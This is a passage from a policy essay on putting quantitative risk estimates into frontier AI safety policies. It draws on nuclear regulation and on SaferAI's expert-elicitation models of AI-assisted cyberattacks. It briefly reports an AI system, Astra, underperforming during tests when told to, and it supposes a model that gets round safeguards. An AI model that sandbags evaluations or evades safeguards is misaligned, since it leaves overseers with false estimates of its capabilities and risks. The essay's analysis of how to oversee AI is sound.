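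Both companies have asked for stricter national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for "mandatory, capability-based" regulation. His proposal would keep the thresholds that companies already use. Amodei's proposal is closer to the nuclear model. Developers would have to assess the risks before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. Regulators could then block any model whose risks they judged unacceptable.

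## What does the record imply for putting risk estimates into AI safety policies?

A regulator that could block dangerous models, as Amodei proposes, would have to decide how much risk is too much. Developers have mostly avoided the question by defining capability thresholds instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed basing these thresholds on risk thresholds, limits on the probability and severity of harm.

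### Using a risk limit to choose capability thresholds

Under this proposal, a company or regulator first decides what level of risk is acceptable. Analysts then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and the company sets its capability thresholds there. Suppose the limit is a one-in-100,000 increase in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts might conclude that a model that could guide a biology student through making a pathogen would exceed it. Testers would then look for that ability, which is much easier to measure than the probability of an attack.

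Risk estimates let a company hold cyber and biological risks to the same standard if it measures both in the same unit, such as expected deaths. American regulators had no common limit, and the cost of their rules per life saved varied more than a millionfold. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues admit that a limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine release decisions, so they want companies to consider the estimates alongside other evidence. For example, a company that crossed a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

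AI safety policies can't copy a risk limit from older industries, because accepted limits vary widely by industry and country. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators accept frequencies from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. AI companies would also have to agree on a baseline. If each company counted only the risk its model added beyond that of the models it expected from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

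### Estimating the risk of AI-assisted ransomware

Researchers led by SaferAI published a way to produce such estimates in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
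3. Estimate these factors for attackers who get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI system could help.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer repeatedly draws values from the ranges an expert gave and multiplies them, which produces a spread of possible yearly losses.

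Invented figures for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, show how the factors combine.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 |
| Expected yearly damage | $100 million | $264 million | 2.64 |

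No single factor doubles, but the total rises by more than two and a half times. Errors multiply in the same way, so if each of the four ratios were double its true value, the total would be 16 times its true value.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. They used two benchmarks to account for help from AI, one of hacking-competition problems and the other of real software flaws. They invited 43 security experts to make estimates, and nine accepted. The nine worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The scenario had ten factors because the researchers split the chance of success into stages. Each expert estimated all ten factors for each of five benchmark tasks, making 50 estimates, and then repeated them after a discussion.

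That was too much work to repeat for every scenario, so for the other eight the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security experts. A human expert checked the results for implausible figures.

The estimates implied that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. In the other two, the estimated risk fell, partly because the AI model making the estimates gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so left out some of the largest losses. In the ransomware scenario, human experts estimated increases in total risk that were sometimes more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They published them so that experts could find exactly where they disagreed, which is a more realistic purpose at this stage.

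### The case against numbers

Other researchers doubt that some of these probabilities mean anything. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity "pseudo-quantification". They object to basing policy on forecasts of rare or unique events in systems that aren't purely physical. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody has a tested theory of how advanced AI would interact with governments, criminals and markets.

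The Forecasting Research Institute's survey supports the objection that AI risks can't be estimated reliably, since changing the question's wording changed the public's median estimate by a factor of 750,000. One reply is that anyone who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. That is true, but it is an argument for taking precautions without a number. The objection is much weaker for ransomware, since police and security companies have records of past attacks.

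*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that older risk regulation generally assumes people know which harms can occur and have established models of their frequency and severity. With frontier AI, there may be important harms that nobody has thought of, so a calculation could be correct for every listed scenario and still miss most of the danger.

A third objection concerns timing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise research on AI safety cases for concentrating on justifying a model's release after the company has built it. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, not just because test flights succeeded. They warn that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", as the Nimrod aircraft's did. A probability calculated just before release has the same weakness, because the company has already paid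 for the training.

### Where AI differs from older industries

AI developers can count small incidents much as engineers count pump failures, but information about real attacks is poor because attackers rarely report their failures and victims often keep quiet. The information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

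Attackers, unlike failing pumps, look for the weakest part of a safety system and change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it, but now increasingly only steals it. Nuclear regulators offer little guidance on quantifying the risk of attack, because NRC staff could not fully quantify the benefit of their own security rule.

The AI system may also behave differently during tests, as Astra did when testers told it to underperform. If tests miss a capability, the estimates for every scenario will be too low together, just as a shared cause can make two pumps fail together. If there is a 10 per cent chance that testers have missed something that makes the true risk 50 times the estimate, the expected risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50, or 5.9 times the estimate, even if the analysts got everything else right. Murray and colleagues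 expect this uncertainty to outweigh every other input in their models.

AI also changes faster than a reactor does. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal who used an AI agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had reported a spying campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. An expert study of a single scenario can take a month of part-time work, so its results may describe an older generation of models. The SaferAI researchers partly allowed for this by also estimating the risk from a system that could solve every task in their benchmarks. Once real models can solve them all, the benchmarks can no longer show how much further the risk has risen.

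Independent regulators are also weaker in AI. The NRC can inspect a plant, demand its records and refuse a change to its licence, whereas AI companies in Europe still choose their own risk limits. Even the NRC relied on the owner's information at Davis-Besse, and an AI regulator would rely on developers for nearly everything it knew about their models.

Some possible losses also have no precedent. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier trial of the SaferAI approach, gives loss of control as an example and notes that the NRC also asks experts to estimate risks. But the NRC's experts judge a machine whose parts engineers understand. Experts in the SaferAI method give a range for the average loss, not for the worst cases, so the total is probably too low if a few incidents cause most of the harm.

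These differences make nuclear plants a poor model for using risk estimates to drop safeguards. Plant owners use their estimates to justify dropping valve tests, but AI estimates are far too uncertain for that. The lessons about incentives apply almost unchanged, because AI companies, like plant owners, calculate figures that could restrict their own business. AI companies can also use risk estimates to rank dangers and search for weak points, since neither requires an accurate figure for total risk.

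### Six features for an AI policy

AI safety policies should set a decision rule before anyone has an estimate. The dispute over the Davis-Besse estimate arose because there was no rule for which comparison to apply, and the NRC's colour-coded findings show that a rule can change behaviour. But Norway's experience with fixed limits suggests that companies may stop looking for improvements once they meet them.

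An AI policy could reduce that problem with a one-sided rule. A high estimate would trigger more tests, stronger safeguards or a delay, but a low estimate would never cancel a safeguard that a capability threshold required. The NRC and HSE already do part of this, since neither lets a favourable calculation make up for failed engineering checks or poor practice. The drawback is that companies may keep some useless safeguards.

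An outside reviewer needs the underlying figures, and someone must be able to withhold something the company wants. The Kansas laboratory's review met both conditions, and the department redid its assessment. Having an independent adviser was not enough to prevent the Nimrod team's mistakes. The power to withhold money is the most plausible explanation for the difference, though two cases can't prove it.

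Analysts should publish a range and say how strong the evidence for it is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of replacing a 40 per cent chance with a range of 25 to 50 per cent. It treats the strength of the evidence as separate information, which can help a decision-maker choose whether to collect more data. The ammonia study suggests getting the range from several independent teams, because each team tends to make its range too narrow. However, a range only helps if people use it, and the EPA's press release on fine particles led with the highest figure in a range.

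Comparing options has the best support of the six. It led to savings in the leaded petrol rule, and it let the ammonia teams agree on the most likely accident even though they disagreed widely about its frequency. An AI company could compare a full release with a release to approved users, or with a release after two more months of work on safeguards. American agencies often didn't compare options even when they had the necessary cost models, so a policy should require it.

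Officials who override an estimate should write down why at the time. The NRC recorded its reasoning on Davis-Besse a year late, and investigators never established how much the estimate had mattered. The case is good evidence that missing records prevent accountability, but it doesn't show that written reasons lead to better decisions. For several rules, the NRC explained why it went beyond its figures, but its choices still followed no consistent threshold.

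Finally, analysts should compare their estimates with later events. NRC studies did this for pumps, valves and whole safety systems, and learned which early estimates were reliable. AI analysts could do the same for frequent, smaller harms. One SaferAI model predicts that gangs will carry out many more ransomware attacks once AI systems can solve every task in a benchmark. Security companies should be able to see such an increase. If attacks don't increase, something in the model is wrong. The cause of an increase would be harder to establish, because criminals' methods and AI systems are changing at the same time.

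AI policies already contain parts of most of these features.

| Feature | What exists now |
|---|---|
| Rule fixed beforehand | Capability thresholds, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms. None of the cyber thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected gives a numerical probability of harm |
| Outside reviewer with access | Some policies provide for audits, but developers publish few risk estimates for anyone to check |
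| Uncertainty range | The EU code lets companies describe risks in words, without a range |
| Comparison of options | OpenAI mostly compared Astra with its previous model |
| Written reasons | Companies that sign the EU code must explain why they accept the remaining risk |
| Checks against events | OpenAI tested whether its public safeguards would have stopped the Hugging Face attack |

### When the range is wider than the limit can handle

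Suppose a company estimates that a model has between a one-in-100,000 and a one-in-100 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $10 billion. Its limit is one in 1,000. That range runs from a hundredth of the limit to ten times the limit, so the company can't use the limit to decide whether to release the model.

The company is also considering a safeguard that would cut the risk fivefold and cost $5 million a year.

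| True yearly chance | Chance with the safeguard | Within the limit? | Expected loss avoided each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 | With or without it | $80,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | With or without it | $800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | At the limit without it, within with it | $8 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | Neither | $80 million |

The safeguard reduces the risk in every row, so the company can prefer it without knowing which row is correct. But it is worth its cost only if the true chance is above about one in 1,600, and the range is too wide to show whether it is.

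Averaging over the range does not settle the decision, because the result depends on which average is used and on the top of the range. If the analysts think each tenfold band of the range is equally likely, the median chance is about one in 3,200, which is within the limit, but the mean is about one in 690, which is above it. At the mean, the safeguard would avoid about $12 million in losses a year, easily enough to justify its cost. But about 90 per cent of the mean comes from the band between one in 1,000 and one in 100. If the analysts lowered the top of the range to one in 300, the mean would fall to about one in 1,750, the model would pass, and the safeguard would no longer be worth $5 million.

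Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He is right that the mean describes the typical case poorly, since two-thirds of this range is below the limit. It is still the relevant figure for expected losses, because the unlikely high values account for most of them. But, as in the reactor example, the mean depends on the part of the range that analysts know least about.

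Even the comparison depends on the safeguard working equally well in every case. Suppose that in the one-in-100 case the model is unusually good at getting round safeguards, so the safeguard cuts the risk by only a tenth. It would then prevent $10 million in expected losses instead of $80 million, and a different kind of safeguard might be better. The company should therefore check whether what makes the risk high would also weaken the safeguard.

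### Three ways the estimates could do harm

An early estimate can influence later ones. Suppose the company publishes a chance of one in 10,000, and a year later asks analysts to assess a new model. Without the old figure they would have said one in 500, which is above the limit. If the old figure influenced them as strongly as the wheel of fortune influenced guesses about African countries, their estimate would move 36 per cent of the way towards the old figure on a logarithmic scale, to about one in 1,500, and the new model would pass.

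SaferAI researchers tested whether an expert would accept false figures by giving a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. That is encouraging, but a reviewer who caught only half of such errors would catch all three one time in eight. It is also easier to reject a false figure in a familiar field than in one where nobody knows the answer. It would be safer for a new team to produce its estimate before seeing the old one, and to publish both.

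A company could also meet its limit by adjusting the inputs. A biological attack involves having the idea, obtaining the pathogen, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. If analysts reduced each of these five probabilities by a quarter, the overall probability would fall more than fourfold, for example from one in 300 to about one in 1,260, and no single change would look suspicious. The owner of Watts Bar revised its risk estimate by about as much, and outsiders could not tell whether the revision was justified.

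Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, so that none of them knows how close the total is to the limit. This should make deliberate adjustment harder, although the company could still choose lenient assessors. But as Murray and colleagues describe, experts who estimate narrow steps separately may each imagine a different attack, and the combined figure may not describe any attack that could happen. An outside reviewer should therefore check that the steps fit together and compare each change with the previous version.

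The company might also use its figure to end an argument, as the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission did with her poker comparison. That would be a mistake if the figure covered only a few scenarios. The SaferAI researchers say they cannot yet produce a total for all cyber risks, and for simplicity their calculations add nothing for routes to harm they left out. Their scenarios also favour kinds of attack that have happened before.

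A company that puts the chance of a disaster at one in 10,000 should have to list the scenarios it counted and the ones it knows it left out. Many companies cannot do this yet. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their AI systems.
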